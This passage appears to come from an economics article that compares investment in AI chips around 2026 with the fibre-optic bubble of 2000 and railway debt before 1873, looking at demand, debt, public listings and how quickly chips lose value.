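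The evidence of demand is also better for AI chips than it was for fibre. Telecommunications executives around 2000 predicted a shortage of capacity, while AI companies in 2026 are paying more to rent four-year-old chips. A fall in the share of capacity being used would be a warning sign. On the Swiss university network's link to America, traffic grew by 88 percent a year between 1996 and early 2001 while capacity grew by 165 percent, so the share in use was falling well before the worst of the crash.

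Some of Goldfarb and Kirsch's conditions for a bubble now hold more strongly. Until November 2026 the public could invest in the leading labs only indirectly, through companies such as Microsoft or Amazon. Anthropic's listing lets inexperienced investors buy shares in a company whose fortunes depend almost entirely on AI. Debt is another danger. According to EconoFact, American railway companies borrowed heavily before 1873, and when investors stopped buying their bonds, many went bankrupt and caused one of New York's biggest banks to fail. Alphabet could survive a similar loss of confidence more easily than a small data-centre company that has to keep refinancing its loans.

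Misjudging timing would hurt AI investors more than any other mistake. A fibre-optic cable that lay unused for eight years could still carry data. If AI chips lose a quarter of their value each year, they would retain only a tenth of it after eight years. At that rate, a glut of chips would also shrink quickly, because the stock's value would halve in about two and a half years if companies stopped buying. The buildings that house the chips and their power supply would last much longer, but they cost less than the chips.
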